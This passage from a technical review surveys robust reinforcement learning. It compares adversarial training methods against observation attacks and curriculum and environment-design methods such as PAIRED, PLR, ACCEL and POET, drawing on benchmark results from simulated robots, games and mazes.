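Li and colleagues also trained policies only against the strongest adversary, which is the max-min objective applied to observations. The table compares four kinds of training. Each cell lists the average return without an attack, followed by the return under the most damaging of the six attacks.

| Task and ε | Ordinary training | KL penalty (2020) | Strongest adversary | BARPO (2025) |
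|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 0.075 | 3081 / 79 | 3518 / 1286 | 2101 / 1001 | 3684 / 1340 |
| Walker2d, 0.05 | 4662 / 336 | 4875 / 997 | 2095 / 1270 | 4732 / 2699 |
| HalfCheetah, 0.15 | 5048 / −213 | 4780 / 1443 | 1412 / 1079 | 4837 / 3181 |
| Ant, 0.15 | 5381 / −3107 | 5367 / 2355 | 1709 / 1648 | 5024 / 2825 |

Training against the strongest adversary with a max-min objective reduced normal returns by between 32% and 72%. The worst attack cut the remaining return by a further amount, from about 4% on Ant to 52% on Hopper, whereas ordinary policies lost more than 90% on every task. But on three of the four tasks, the adversarially trained policies earned less under the worst attack than policies trained with the simpler penalty.

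If a policy can in theory be both optimal and robust, the problem must lie in how training searches for it. Gradient training improves a policy in small steps and stops where no small step helps. Against the strongest adversary, a policy with a single weak spot scores very badly. The small steps from a cautious policy to a better one may temporarily create such weak spots and lower the score, so training stays at the cautious policy. In an example with two states and two actions, Li and colleagues found that about a third of starting policies got stuck at a poor solution in this way.

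Their remedy, BARPO, uses a weaker adversary, which searches for the false observation that most changes the policy's action distribution, whether or not the change does harm. The 2020 penalty uses the same search but penalizes that change directly, whereas in BARPO the policy acts on the false observation and learns from the resulting reward. With this adversary alone, returns without an attack were 75% to 156% higher than with the strongest adversary. On HalfCheetah and Ant, they were still only about 3,600, far below those from ordinary training. The version in the table also mixes in ordinary training on true observations, which closed most of the remaining gap.

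BARPO loses 4% of normal return on HalfCheetah and 7% on Ant, and gains on the other two tasks. The trade-off between normal and attacked performance is therefore much smaller than the max-min results suggest. But the policies still lose between 34% and 64% of their return under the worst attack, at attack budgets the experimenters chose.

### Estimating an attack from ordinary episodes

The KL penalty ignores long-term effects, while a learned adversary needs extra simulation. Andam and colleagues try to avoid both problems with Adversarial Importance Sampling, or Advis, which estimates the return under attack from episodes that the policy has already played:

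1. For each state in an episode, calculate bounds on the average action that the network could output for any observation within ε.
2. Use these bounds to estimate how likely the recorded action would have been under attack. For an action that turned out better than expected, take the lowest possible probability. For any other action, take the highest.
3. Divide this by the probability that the policy actually gave the action when it collected the episode.
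4. Multiply these ratios along the episode, and weight the episode's return by the product.

The average of the weighted returns estimates the policy's return under attack. Training can then maximize this estimate, or penalize the policy when the estimate falls below the normal return.

The method's weakness is that it multiplies the ratios from every step of an episode. Over 100 steps, the weight is about 0.00003 if every ratio is 0.9 and about 14,000 if every ratio is 1.1, so a few episodes can dominate the estimate. Andam and colleagues use shorter stretches of each episode and limit extreme weights. They also start with a small ε and raise it during training, so that the attacked policy never differs too much from the one that collected the data.

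In tests on MuJoCo tasks, Advis had better worst-case performance than earlier methods. Each policy faced 2,328 learned attackers, compared with 30 to 200 in previous studies, because the settings that produce the strongest attacker against one policy often produce a weak one against another. A small set of attackers can therefore make a fragile policy look robust. In the table above, too, a better-tuned attacker could push the returns under attack lower, so the true worst case may be lower than the returns shown but cannot be higher.

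### Raising the attack strength in stages

Choosing a single attack budget ε for all of training is difficult. Wu and Vorobeychik found that on Atari games a small budget gave poor protection against stronger attacks, while a large one made training unstable and added little robustness. They also got poor results from what they call a naive curriculum, which trains at ε = 1/255, continues from the resulting policy at 2/255, and so on.

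Their own method is Bootstrapped Opportunistic Adversarial Curriculum Learning (BCL). It works as follows:

1. Start from a policy that already copes with a small attack. For Pong this was a RADIAL policy that withstood 3/255.
2. Set a rising sequence of budgets, each 1/255 larger than the one before.
3. At each budget, train several times from the best policy so far. The maximum was three runs for Pong and five for the game BankHeist.
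4. Score each result by its normal return plus its average return under attacks at the current and previous budgets. Carry the best one forward.
5. Test that policy at larger budgets, and continue training at the first one it fails to withstand.

The score includes the normal return because policies that performed well without an attack trained more stably in later stages. A more conservative version of BCL omits the last step and trains at every budget.

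Final Pong scores range from −21 to 21. The table shows each method's median score over three complete repetitions, under the most damaging of four attacks.

| Training | No attack | 10/255 | 20/255 | 25/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 21.0 | −21.0 | −21.0 | −21.0 |
| One fixed budget | 21.0 | 18.0 | −0.8 | −19.4 |
| Naive curriculum | 21.0 | 20.4 | −21.0 | −21.0 |
| BCL, every stage | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
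| BCL with skipping | 21.0 | 21.0 | 20.9 | 20.9 |

Earlier methods had tolerated at most about 5/255 in Pong, so BCL raised the limit fivefold without reducing normal performance. Gains in other games were uneven. In BankHeist at 15/255, the best version of BCL scored 962, compared with 16 for the 2020 penalty. In Freeway, the best version scored 33.4 against the penalty's 19.3 at 10/255, but only 21.2 against 20.0 at 20/255.

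Some policies resist gradient attacks only because their gradients are close to zero, which gives the attacks no direction to follow. Wu and Vorobeychik found this in one variant of BCL on Pong, so they added attacks that try 1,000 random starting points. These often did more damage to such policies than PGD did. However, none of the four attacks learns a strategy over a whole game, so the near-perfect scores in Pong show robustness to strong attacks on single decisions. A learned adversary might do more damage.

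### Letting the policy's progress set the difficulty

A curriculum does not need a fixed list of budgets. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training*, give the adversary a reward that makes it look for tasks that are hard but possible:

adversary's reward = −α · (policy's return) + (1 − α) · (best achievable return)

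Training another agent in the conditions the adversary creates provides an estimate of the best achievable return. The adversary is the usual worst-case adversary at α = 1 and maximizes half the policy's regret at α = ½.

Suppose the adversary can put a car in one of three situations: a blocked lane, where the car earns 0 and no driver could earn more; a narrow gap, where it earns 2 out of a possible 10; or an open road, where it earns 9 out of 10. With α = 1, the adversary's rewards for these are 0, −2 and −9, so it blocks the lane. With α = ½, they are 0, 4 and 0.5, so it chooses the gap. Once the car learns to earn 9 in the gap, the adversary's reward there drops to 0.5 and it has to find a harder situation, so the difficulty rises without a preset schedule.

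Huang and colleagues tested this on disturbances to the environment rather than to observations. In a simulated motorway merge, the adversary controlled how aggressively another car drove. The worst-case adversary soon learned to block the lane, and after about 20 rounds of training the policy's reward stayed at its lowest level. With α = ½, the policy learned to merge and then move straight to the far lane to avoid a collision.

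In a lunar-landing game with delayed controls, α = 0.4 and α = 0.5 gave robust policies, while 0.6 and 1 made them too cautious and 0 left them fragile. The useful range was narrow, but a version that tuned α automatically did about as well as the best fixed value. The policy's updates also account for how the adversary will respond, which made training steadier than with ordinary alternating updates. This requires extra computation that grows with the square of the number of network parameters.

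In *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments*, Panda, Perrusquía and Guo (2025) trained a simulated drone to reach a target while avoiding moving obstacles. They started from a policy trained against disturbed actions, then exposed it to PGD attacks on its observations, raising the attack strength ε from 2.0 to 5.0 in steps of 0.25.

At each stage, the method also tries to keep the critic from changing abruptly by pulling the distribution of its temporal-difference errors towards the distribution from the previous stage. These errors are the gaps between the critic's estimate of future return and the reward received plus its discounted estimate for the next step. The policy should then retain what it learned against weaker attacks.

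The test used a different kind of attack, a constant error in the drone's satellite position. The curriculum policy reached the target within 500 steps in about 99–100% of flights, compared with 20–24% for the best of the other robust methods. Ordinary training did better than several of those methods, which suggests that training for robustness to the wrong disturbance can hurt performance. When the false position shifted gradually to make obstacles seem farther away, most policies still reached the target, and the curriculum policy needed up to 22% fewer steps than the best robust alternative.

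These figures warrant some caution. The drone succeeded if it arrived in time, even if it came too close to an obstacle on the way. Training did not include the constant position error, but the researchers chose the final policy, from the stage at ε = 4.0, partly by its performance under that attack. They also left tests with independently trained policies to future work, although repeated training runs in this field often give very different results.

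### Is it the order or the extra training?

A curriculum usually involves more training than the method it replaces. In Pong, training at one fixed budget took a single run of 4.5 million frames. BCL without skipping took 66 such runs, three at each of 22 budgets, and BCL with skipping took about 19. Training longer at one budget might have closed some of the gap.

The naive curriculum took about 25 runs, more than BCL with skipping, and still lost every point at 25/255, so neither gradually strengthening the attack nor a large amount of training was enough. Unlike the naive curriculum, BCL started from a partly robust policy and could choose the best of several runs at each stage. The selection probably mattered a great deal, because training was erratic and, without selection, one bad stage can ruin all the later ones. In three repetitions of the naive curriculum, the scores at 10/255 were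 −21.0, 20.4 and 21.0.

Wu and Vorobeychik also tested two games with a more stable learning algorithm, using only one run per stage, so there was no selection among runs. In FruitBot at 20/255, training with a single budget scored 24.4 on the training levels and the curriculum scored 24.2, so strengthening the attack gradually made no visible difference. In Jumper at 40/255, the single-budget runs scored between 3.5 and 4.0, and the curriculum runs between 6.0 and 7.8. However, the curriculum took four runs of 25 million steps each, while the single-budget policies had only one. The higher Jumper scores could therefore come from gradual training, the extra practice or both.

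A comparison of schedules by Ayabe, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Adversarial Fine-Tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control*, comes closer to doing so. They disturbed motor commands, and scheduled how often attacks occurred rather than how strong they were. Each policy first learned from recorded data without disturbances. It then trained with a fixed attack probability, one that rose steadily, or one that adapted to its progress:

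change in attack probability = η · (latest smoothed score − previous smoothed score)

Attacks become more frequent as the policy improves and rarer as it gets worse. The constant η sets how quickly this frequency changes. The table gives scores under attack, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and an expert without disturbances scores 100.

| Task | Fixed, 1M steps | Rising, 1M | Adaptive, 1M | Rising, 3M | Adaptive, 3M |
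|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 83.5 | 30.7 | 87.9 | 79.1 | 81.5 |
| HalfCheetah | 55.3 | 58.7 | 63.4 | 76.4 | 75.1 |
| Ant | 91.6 | 84.6 | 98.2 | 117.7 | 118.5 |

After one million training steps each, the adaptive schedule beat the fixed one by 4 to 8 points. Two million more steps with the adaptive schedule produced larger gains on two of the three tasks, about 12 points on HalfCheetah and 20 on Ant, but lowered the Hopper score by 6. Ayabe and colleagues did not report the fixed schedule's scores after three million steps, so those might have caught up. The fixed schedule also attacked with a probability of only 0.1 on HalfCheetah and Ant, so the policies may have faced different amounts of attack during training.

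The rising and adaptive schedules are easier to compare, because Ayabe and colleagues matched their average attack probability. By three million steps, both gave about the same protection. Without an attack, the adaptive policies scored higher on all three tasks: 97.5 versus 76.5 on Hopper, 93.0 versus 88.7 on HalfCheetah and 130.8 versus 123.7 on Ant. They attribute this difference to the store of past experience from which the policy learns. Under a steadily rising schedule, attacked episodes gradually replace the normal ones in that store, and the policy forgets how to walk when it is not under attack.

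That is some evidence that timing matters even when the amount of attack is equal. The evidence is weak on Hopper because the adaptive policy's score without an attack went from 100.2 to 75.0 and then to 97.5 in successive measurements.

Panda and colleagues varied how much the curriculum raised ε at each stage. Steps of 0.25 gave higher and steadier rewards than steps of 1.0 or 2.0. But smaller steps also mean more stages, 13 instead of four or two, and the method trains for a set number of episodes at each stage. Like the Pong comparison, this one therefore doesn't separate the effect of smaller steps from that of longer training. A cleaner experiment would train two policies for equally long on the same attack strengths, one in rising order and one in random order.

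### Defences applied when the policy acts

Some defences add protection at test time without changing the trained network. CARRL, which Michael Everett, Björn Lütjens and Jonathan How published in 2021, assumes that the true state could be anywhere within ε of the reading. It calculates a lower bound on each action's estimated value over all those states and takes the action with the highest bound. If one action could be worth anything from 2 to 9 and another from 4 to 6, it chooses the second. Wu and Vorobeychik note that these bounds are suitable only for observations made up of few numbers, which rules out camera images.

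For drones, Panda and colleagues describe defences that authenticate the satellite signal or compare it with inertial sensors and cameras. These checks can stop a false reading before it reaches the policy, but they are not adversarial training. A good result with them is weak evidence that the policy itself is robust, because the policy may be as fragile as before if a false reading gets through.

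## How can training environments be generated to suit the policy?

Unsupervised environment design (UED) changes the training environment itself, such as the maze, road or terrain, whereas the adversaries described so far mostly push a robot or falsify its sensor readings. The designer builds a simulator but leaves some of its parameters free, such as the positions of the walls in a maze or the height of the steps on a staircase. A second program, the teacher, keeps resetting these parameters during training based on the policy's results, so nobody has to label environments as easy or hard.

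### What should the teacher maximize?

Dennis and colleagues introduced the framework in 2020 and showed that it covers several older methods, which differ in what the teacher maximizes. A teacher whose score is the same for every environment picks one at random, which is domain randomization. A teacher that maximizes the negative of the policy's return is a worst-case adversary. Dennis and colleagues proposed a teacher that maximizes regret, the gap between the best achievable return and the policy's own.

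They compared the three in a maze task where the policy sees only a 5×5 patch of tiles and has to find a goal in a room of 13×13 tiles. Randomly placed blocks rarely form walls in this room. A straight wall with one doorway needs blocks on 12 particular tiles. If 50 blocks land at random on the 167 tiles not occupied by the start and the goal, the chance of filling those 12 is about one in five million. There are 338 ways to position such a wall and doorway, so roughly one random maze in 16,000 contains one.

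The worst-case adversary needs only four blocks, placed around the goal, to build the impossible mazes described earlier. In the experiments, policies trained against this adversary learned to solve mazes only about as long as those solved by policies trained on random mazes. Using a population of adversaries and policies did not help.

### How PAIRED works

Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design (PAIRED) trains three learners. The protagonist is the policy that the designer will eventually use. The antagonist is a second policy for the same task, and the teacher builds the mazes. Each round goes as follows:

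1. The teacher places the start, the goal and up to 50 blocks, one at a time.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each play several episodes in the finished maze.
3. The algorithm estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. The teacher and the antagonist update to raise this number, and the protagonist updates to lower it.

A policy that reaches the goal after M of the 250 allowed steps earns 1 − 0.9M/250, and a policy that never reaches it earns 0. Suppose the protagonist fails in three mazes. In the first, blocks enclose the goal, so the antagonist fails too and the estimated regret is 0. In the second, the antagonist reaches the goal in 50 steps and the regret is 0.82. In the third, it needs 200 steps and the regret is 0.28. The teacher therefore earns nothing for the impossible maze and most for the easiest maze the protagonist can't yet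 solve. Once the protagonist solves that maze as quickly as the antagonist, the teacher has to find a harder one.

This process needs some solvable mazes at the start. Dennis and colleagues also tried a teacher that chose what to put on each tile of the room, one tile at a time. The protagonist then learned to solve mazes with an average path of about 2 steps, compared with about 15 with the usual teacher. The researchers suspect that the untrained tile-by-tile teacher built mostly impossible mazes, so both policies failed and neither they nor the teacher learned anything.

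### What the theorem guarantees

Minimax regret chooses a policy that succeeds wherever success is possible, provided such a policy exists and the gap between successes and failures is wider than the spread within either class. This theorem describes the criterion and doesn't cover the training procedure.

If the gap is C, a policy that succeeds in every solvable environment has a regret below C everywhere, because its result is always in the same class as that of the best available policy. A policy that fails in a solvable environment has a regret of at least C there, so minimizing the largest regret rules it out.

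The maze reward in these experiments does not meet the theorem's condition on the gap between success and failure. A success earns between 0.1 and 1 and a failure earns 0, so the gap is 0.1, while successes differ by up to 0.9. A flat, undiscounted reward of 1 for reaching the goal would meet the condition.

A second theorem connects the criterion to PAIRED. It assumes that the three learners have reached a Nash equilibrium, where no learner can do better by changing its own behaviour alone. It also assumes that the teacher and antagonist could not do better by changing theirs together. Under these assumptions, the protagonist follows a minimax regret policy.

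Training does not guarantee such an equilibrium. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) explains that learning is unstable because the curriculum determines the experience that changes the policy, and the policy's behaviour determines the next curriculum. Each learner is therefore adapting to the other as it changes.

*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) notes that exact regret requires the optimal policy, for which PAIRED's antagonist is only a substitute. If the antagonist and protagonist both fail in a solvable maze, the estimated regret is zero, and the teacher gets no reward for building more mazes like it.

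### Did PAIRED's policies transfer to new mazes?

Dennis and colleagues tested the policies on mazes not used in training, with ten trials for each of five training runs. On a hand-designed labyrinth, policies trained with PAIRED succeeded in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for worst-case training and none for domain randomization. On a more irregular maze, the PAIRED policies succeeded in 18% of trials and the others in none.

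They also trained a simulated one-legged hopper while an adversary twisted its joints. Over the first 300 rounds, the adversary's strength rose to equal the hopper's. At full strength, the worst-case adversary drove the hopper's reward to zero, where it stayed for the rest of training. PAIRED's adversary kept the task feasible, and the hopper trained against it coped better with changes in mass and friction.

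Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) point out in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* that the original maze comparison limited random mazes to 25 blocks, half of what PAIRED's teacher could use. When they gave both methods 50 blocks, domain randomization did better than PAIRED. Random mazes with that many blocks were complex enough to teach the policy to navigate, even though they seldom contained long walls.

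PAIRED's teacher is also difficult to train. It makes about fifty placements and then receives a single score, which does not show which placements made the maze useful. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, reward the generator more often to reduce this problem. Combining these more frequent rewards with a new estimate of regret consistently beat existing methods, especially in larger environments.

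### Prioritized Level Replay

A teacher can generate environments at random, store the useful ones and reuse them, without having to learn to build environments. *Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020) introduced this method, known as PLR. Researchers in this field usually call one environment a "level", as in a video game.

PLR scores each environment by the average size of the critic's errors in estimating future return there. In an environment that is far too hard, the policy always fails and the critic learns to predict this, so the errors are small. They are also small in an environment the policy has mastered. Large errors tend to occur in environments at the limit of the policy's ability, where it sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails.

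The probability of replaying an environment combines its score with the time since its last use:

P = (1 − ρ) · P(score) + ρ · P(staleness)

The first term weights environments by the rank of their scores. In the simplest setting, the weights are 1, ½, ⅓ and so on, starting from the highest score. The second term favours environments that the policy has not visited for a long time, because their scores were computed with an older version of the policy. The constant ρ balances the two terms.

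On Procgen, a collection of 16 games with randomly generated levels, policies trained on 200 levels of each game and were then tested on new ones. Choosing training levels with PLR rather than uniformly significantly improved results on 10 of the 16 games. Combined with the best earlier method, which alters the images during training, PLR raised the average test return by 76% over standard training.

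The original PLR has no guarantee of robustness. It trains on the new random environments as well as the replayed ones, so the policy may give up performance in rare, difficult environments to do better in typical ones. The 2021 paper by Jiang and colleagues calculates how much this can matter. If a share p of training uses environments with the highest regret and the rest uses random ones, then at equilibrium

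largest regret ≤ smallest possible largest regret + 2(1 − p) · (range of returns)

For returns between 0 and 1, the last term is 1 when p = 0.5, so the bound guarantees nothing because regret can never exceed 1. The term falls to 0.2 at p = 0.9 and to 0 at p = 1.

Their robust version of PLR follows from this formula. The policy plays each new random environment only to produce a score, and learns only from replayed environments. The robust version also replaces the critic's error, which does not measure regret, with a score that comes closer, such as the highest return so far in that environment minus the critic's estimate. With exact regret, the equilibrium policy would minimize the largest regret, but Jiang and colleagues stress that they have no proof that training reaches an equilibrium.

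Learning from less data also worked better in practice. In the maze experiment, mazes had up to 25 blocks, and each method trained for 250 million steps in each of ten runs. Average scores on eight new mazes were 0.6 for robust PLR, 0.5 for the original PLR, 0.4 for domain randomization (random mazes alone), 0.2 for PAIRED and 0.0 for the worst-case adversary. Robust PLR learned from only about half of its steps. Training it for 500 million steps, which gave it as many updates as the original PLR, raised its score to 0.7. Adding replay to PAIRED raised its score to 0.4, the same as domain randomization.

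In a car-racing game with 20 test tracks copied from Formula 1 circuits, robust PLR again did best, and PAIRED did worse than domain randomization. PAIRED's teacher found tracks that happened to suit the antagonist. By training on them, the protagonist learned behavior that failed even on simple tracks, and the teacher's tracks gradually became simpler instead of harder. An antagonist that merely differs from the protagonist can thus produce high estimated regret in environments that aren't useful for training.

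Replay also works when the environment includes an opponent. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) describes MAESTRO, a method for two-player games that keeps a separate store of high-regret environments for each opponent. Choosing the opponent and environment separately can miss the combination with the highest regret, because that combination need not contain the opponent or the environment that is hardest on average.

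### ACCEL: editing the environments that work

PLR can only select from what its random generator happens to produce. If useful environments are rare, it may take a long time to find one, and it can't build on those it has already found. Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, address this with ACCEL, which makes small changes to high-regret environments:

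1. Fill a store with simple environments, such as empty rooms.
2. Choose one with high estimated regret and train the policy in it.
3. Make a few random edits, for instance by adding or removing blocks or moving the goal.
4. Let the policy play the edited version without learning from it, and estimate its regret.
5. Keep the edited version if the estimate is high enough, and repeat.

Editing environments to make new ones relies on regret changing gradually, so that a small edit to a useful environment usually gives another useful one. Over many edits, an empty room can become a complex maze. One pictured maze was produced from another through more than 60 generations of edits. An early version of the policy couldn't solve the resulting maze, but later versions could.

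Parker-Holder and colleagues tested ACCEL on twelve mazes and on a two-legged walker. The walker had to cross stumps, pits, stairs and rough ground, and eight free parameters set the size and number of these obstacles. The walker returns in the table are averages over six test courses, where a return of about 300 means walking the whole course well. PLR here means the robust version.

| Training | Success in 12 mazes | Walker's average return |
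|---|---|---|
| Worst-case adversary | 5% | −6 |
| PAIRED | 39% | −3 |
| Domain randomization | 62% | 61 |
| PLR | 71% | 103 |
| ACCEL, starting from random environments | 88% | 141 |
| ACCEL, starting from easy environments | 90% | 203 |

The maze figures for PAIRED and the worst-case adversary come from earlier experiments with somewhat different training, so the closest comparison is between ACCEL and PLR. The researchers used three of the twelve test mazes to choose their training settings. Leaving these out makes little difference. ACCEL starting from empty rooms averages 91% on the other nine, and PLR averages 72%.

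The policies were trained on mazes of 15×15 tiles, including the outer wall, and much larger mazes were harder for them. On mazes of 51×51 tiles, ACCEL succeeded in 53% of trials and PLR in 25%. The successful policies roughly followed the left-hand wall, which solves any maze whose walls are all connected. Despite this strategy, ACCEL's success rate fell to 8% at 101×101 tiles, compared with 4% for PLR and domain randomization.

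To test whether editing itself was responsible, the researchers replaced each edited maze with a fresh random one. After shorter training, the policy's success rate on new mazes was 58% without editing and 79% with random edits. It was 74% with an editor trained to produce mazes with high estimated regret, so random edits were good enough.

Starting from easy environments made almost no difference in the mazes but a large difference for the walker. Most randomly generated courses are too hard for an untrained walker, which learns to stand still because it loses 100 points if it falls. ACCEL's results on this task are therefore due in large part to the easy start, as well as to its choice of environments.

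### POET: a separate policy for each environment

ACCEL took the idea of evolving environments from an earlier method, the Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer, or POET. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, wanted a program that would keep inventing harder problems and solving them. POET keeps up to 20 environments at a time, each with its own policy. It begins with flat ground and repeats three operations:

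- It makes random changes to environments whose policies already do well. It keeps a new environment only if a current policy scores between 50 and 300 there, which excludes courses that are hopeless or trivial, and it gives priority to courses unlike the existing ones.
- It trains each policy in its own environment.
- It tries policies in each other's environments, and replaces a policy if another one does better.

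Like regret in PAIRED and ACCEL, the score limits keep out impossible courses, but the designer has to set the limits by hand for each task.

Wang and colleagues tested POET on the two-legged walker, where a score of 230 counted as success. They trained new policies directly on courses that POET had created and solved. On three courses with wide gaps, rough ground or high stumps, the best of five direct attempts scored 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6. The walkers moved forward and then froze in front of the first serious obstacle.

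A simple curriculum did better, starting on flat ground and raising the difficulty step by step towards one chosen course, with as much computation as POET had used to solve it. It often solved courses with one very difficult feature, but not those with two or three. Exchanging policies between environments seems to explain much of POET's advantage. About half of the attempts to replace a policy with one from another environment succeeded, and without these exchanges POET solved no courses in the hardest category.

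In one POET run, a walker on flat ground learned to shuffle on its knees. POET moved a copy to a course with small stumps, where it kept tripping until it learned to stand up and jump. POET then moved the upright walker back to the flat course, where it scored 349 after further training. The kneeling walker reached only 309 with the same amount of training. Training in a harder environment had improved performance in an easier one, which a curriculum that only moves from easier to harder environments could not have done.

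These results show that POET can solve very hard courses, but they provide little evidence about robustness. Wang and colleagues chose the comparison courses from those POET had already solved, which favours POET. They also trained each policy on one fixed arrangement of obstacles and did not measure how well the policies handled new arrangements.

Parker-Holder and colleagues compared ACCEL with POET. ACCEL trained a single policy for all courses, using less than 0.5% of POET's simulation steps. On new courses from POET's hardest category, it succeeded 12% of the time, compared with 1% for PLR. On six sets of parameters that POET had solved, ACCEL's average success rate was between 0% and 12%, though every trial had a new arrangement of obstacles. POET is better suited to finding a specialist policy for one extreme course, while ACCEL is better suited to training one policy for many courses.

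### How much comes from starting with easy environments?

Nearly all of this evidence comes from mazes and one two-dimensional walker. Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026), in *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*, tested fourteen methods on five simulated four-legged robots in three dimensions. Each method used the same learning algorithm and the same number of policy training steps, and had five runs. The free parameters set the slopes, stairs, gaps, blocks and unevenness of the ground.

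They included random terrain at a tenth of full difficulty, with no selection, as a control that most earlier studies lacked. They also included a standard robotics curriculum, which makes a piece of terrain harder when at least half of the robots on it succeed, and easier when they cover less than half of the intended distance. The table gives success rates in percent for two of the robots, Go1 and Barkour. "Random" is random terrain at a quarter of full difficulty, and "new" is a set of structured terrains, such as staircases and trenches, that no method trained on.

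| Training | Go1, random | Go1, new | Barkour, random | Barkour, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random terrain, full range | 34.9 | 30.2 | 20.9 | 22.3 |
| Random terrain, easy only | 61.6 | 38.6 | 59.5 | 28.3 |
| PAIRED | 28.9 | 37.3 | 23.0 | 27.1 |
| Robust PLR | 45.9 | 38.3 | 33.5 | 37.0 |
| ACCEL | 53.7 | 45.1 | 54.7 | 38.3 |
| Standard robotics curriculum | 62.3 | 45.8 | 60.1 | 42.8 |

Training only on easy ground did better on random terrain than PAIRED, PLR and ACCEL. The test somewhat favours this approach, because the test terrain was at a quarter of full difficulty, close to what it trained on, while PLR and PAIRED worked with the full range. At full difficulty, even the best method succeeded on only 19% of terrains with Go1 and at most 5% with Barkour, so much of the training on full-range terrain was probably wasted on ground the robots could not cross.

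The effect of selection is clearer on new terrain, where ACCEL beat easy-only training by 6.5 percentage points on Go1 and by 10 on Barkour, so its advantage does not come only from the easy start. But the robotics curriculum, which uses no estimate of regret, did at least as well on both robots. The ranking also depends on the robot. With a third robot, Go2, ACCEL succeeded on 33.4% of new terrains and the robotics curriculum on 27.7%. With a fourth, Spot, all fourteen methods were within 3.8 points of each other on random terrain, and a variant of PAIRED did best on new terrain, with 23.2%.

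## Which environments should a curriculum choose?

Calculating regret requires knowing the best achievable return, which is usually unknown, so methods such as Prioritized Level Replay (PLR) and ACCEL rank environments by a substitute score instead. Both of the usual substitutes depend on the critic's estimates of future return.

Positive value loss is high when an episode goes better than the critic expected. The score adds up the critic's temporal-difference errors δ from each step onwards, counting them as positive when things go better than expected. It then replaces negative sums with zero and averages the result over the episode:

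positive value loss = average over t of max( δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + … , 0 )

The constant λ, between 0 and 1, makes later errors count less. Maximum Monte Carlo, or MaxMC, uses the best result so far instead:

MaxMC = average over t of ( highest return so far in this environment − critic's estimate at step t )

With an inaccurate critic, these scores can rank environments in the wrong order. Suppose the return is 1 for success and 0 for failure. In one maze the policy always succeeds, but the critic sees only part of the maze and estimates 0.6 throughout. In a second maze, which is solvable, the policy has always failed and the critic estimates 0.2. MaxMC is 0.4 for the first maze and −0.2 for the second, although the true regrets are 0 and 1.

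In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) checked the substitutes in JaxNav, a simulation in which a wheeled robot uses laser range readings to navigate around obstacles. They collected 2,500 maps on which a trained policy's success rates were spread evenly from 0 to 1. On solvable maps, true regret falls as the success rate rises, but MaxMC rose slightly. Positive value loss was a little higher for maps the policy solved about half the time, but it varied so much that many mastered maps scored just as high. The researchers suspect that the critic causes these problems, because the robot sees too little of the map for the critic to predict how well it will do.

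### Sampling for learnability

Rutherford and colleagues instead score an environment by its learnability, p(1−p), where p is the policy's success rate there. This score doesn't use the critic. The factor p is how often the policy gets a success to learn from, and 1−p is how much it could still improve. The table compares learnability with the failure rate, 1−p, which equals the regret in a solvable environment where success earns 1.

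| Success rate p | Learnability, p(1−p) | Failure rate, 1−p |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

Ranking environments by failure rate puts unsolvable ones first, although their true regret is zero. Learnability gives them the lowest score, even when no one knows they are unsolvable.

On JaxNav, sampling for learnability works as follows:

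1. Generate 5,000 random maps.
2. Let the current policy play each one for 2,000 steps without learning, and record its success rate.
3. Keep the 100 maps with the highest learnability.
4. Train on maps drawn from these 100 for 50 updates, then start again.

Each cycle uses 10 million steps for scoring and about 6.6 million for training. This is practical in a simulator that runs thousands of maps in parallel, where a full run took 46 minutes, compared with 42 for ordinary PLR and 84 for robust PLR. In a slow simulator, scoring could take most of the computing time.

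The researchers also examined the environments that each method had stored for training, averaged over the whole run:

| Method | Average success rate | Average learnability |
|---|---|---|
| PLR with positive value loss | 85% | 0.01 |
| PLR with MaxMC | 84% | 0.02 |
| ACCEL with positive value loss | 94% | 0.01 |
| ACCEL with MaxMC | 97% | 0.01 |
| Sampling for learnability | 59% | 0.22 |

PLR and ACCEL therefore spent much of their training on environments that the policy could already solve.

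Rutherford and colleagues compared robustness using conditional value at risk (CVaR), here the average success rate in each policy's worst environments. They ran each policy for ten episodes in each of 10,000 random solvable environments and selected the fraction where it did worst. They then tested the policy again in those environments, so that bad luck in the first round would not lower its score. On single-robot JaxNav, all methods had similar average success over the full 10,000, but sampling for learnability did best on the worst environments for a wide range of fractions. In the standard maze task, most methods did about equally well on hand-designed test mazes, and sampling for learnability showed an advantage only in the CVaR test.

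Two further experiments suggest that the substitutes for regret, rather than regret itself, caused the poor results. Ranking only the solvable JaxNav maps by failure rate, which approximates true regret, produced a policy that did as well as one trained with learnability. PLR and ACCEL also improved when learnability replaced MaxMC.

Part of learnability's advantage comes from leaving out environments that the policy always or never solves. Giving the same score to every environment with a success rate strictly between 0 and 1 beat PLR and ACCEL on JaxNav, but by a smaller margin than p(1−p) did. Performance on JaxNav also depended on which success rate got the highest score, with 0.6 working best and 0.99 working poorly.

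### What learnability gives up

Learnability gives no worst-case guarantee. Suppose a policy always fails in one solvable environment and always succeeds in all the others. Every environment then has a learnability of zero, so the score gives no reason to train on the one where the policy fails. The policy's regret in that environment is 1, the highest possible, so a teacher using exact regret would choose it.

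The CVaR test would probably not reveal such a weakness. It samples 10,000 environments from the same random generator that supplies the training candidates, so it is unlikely to include one that the generator produces once in a million draws.

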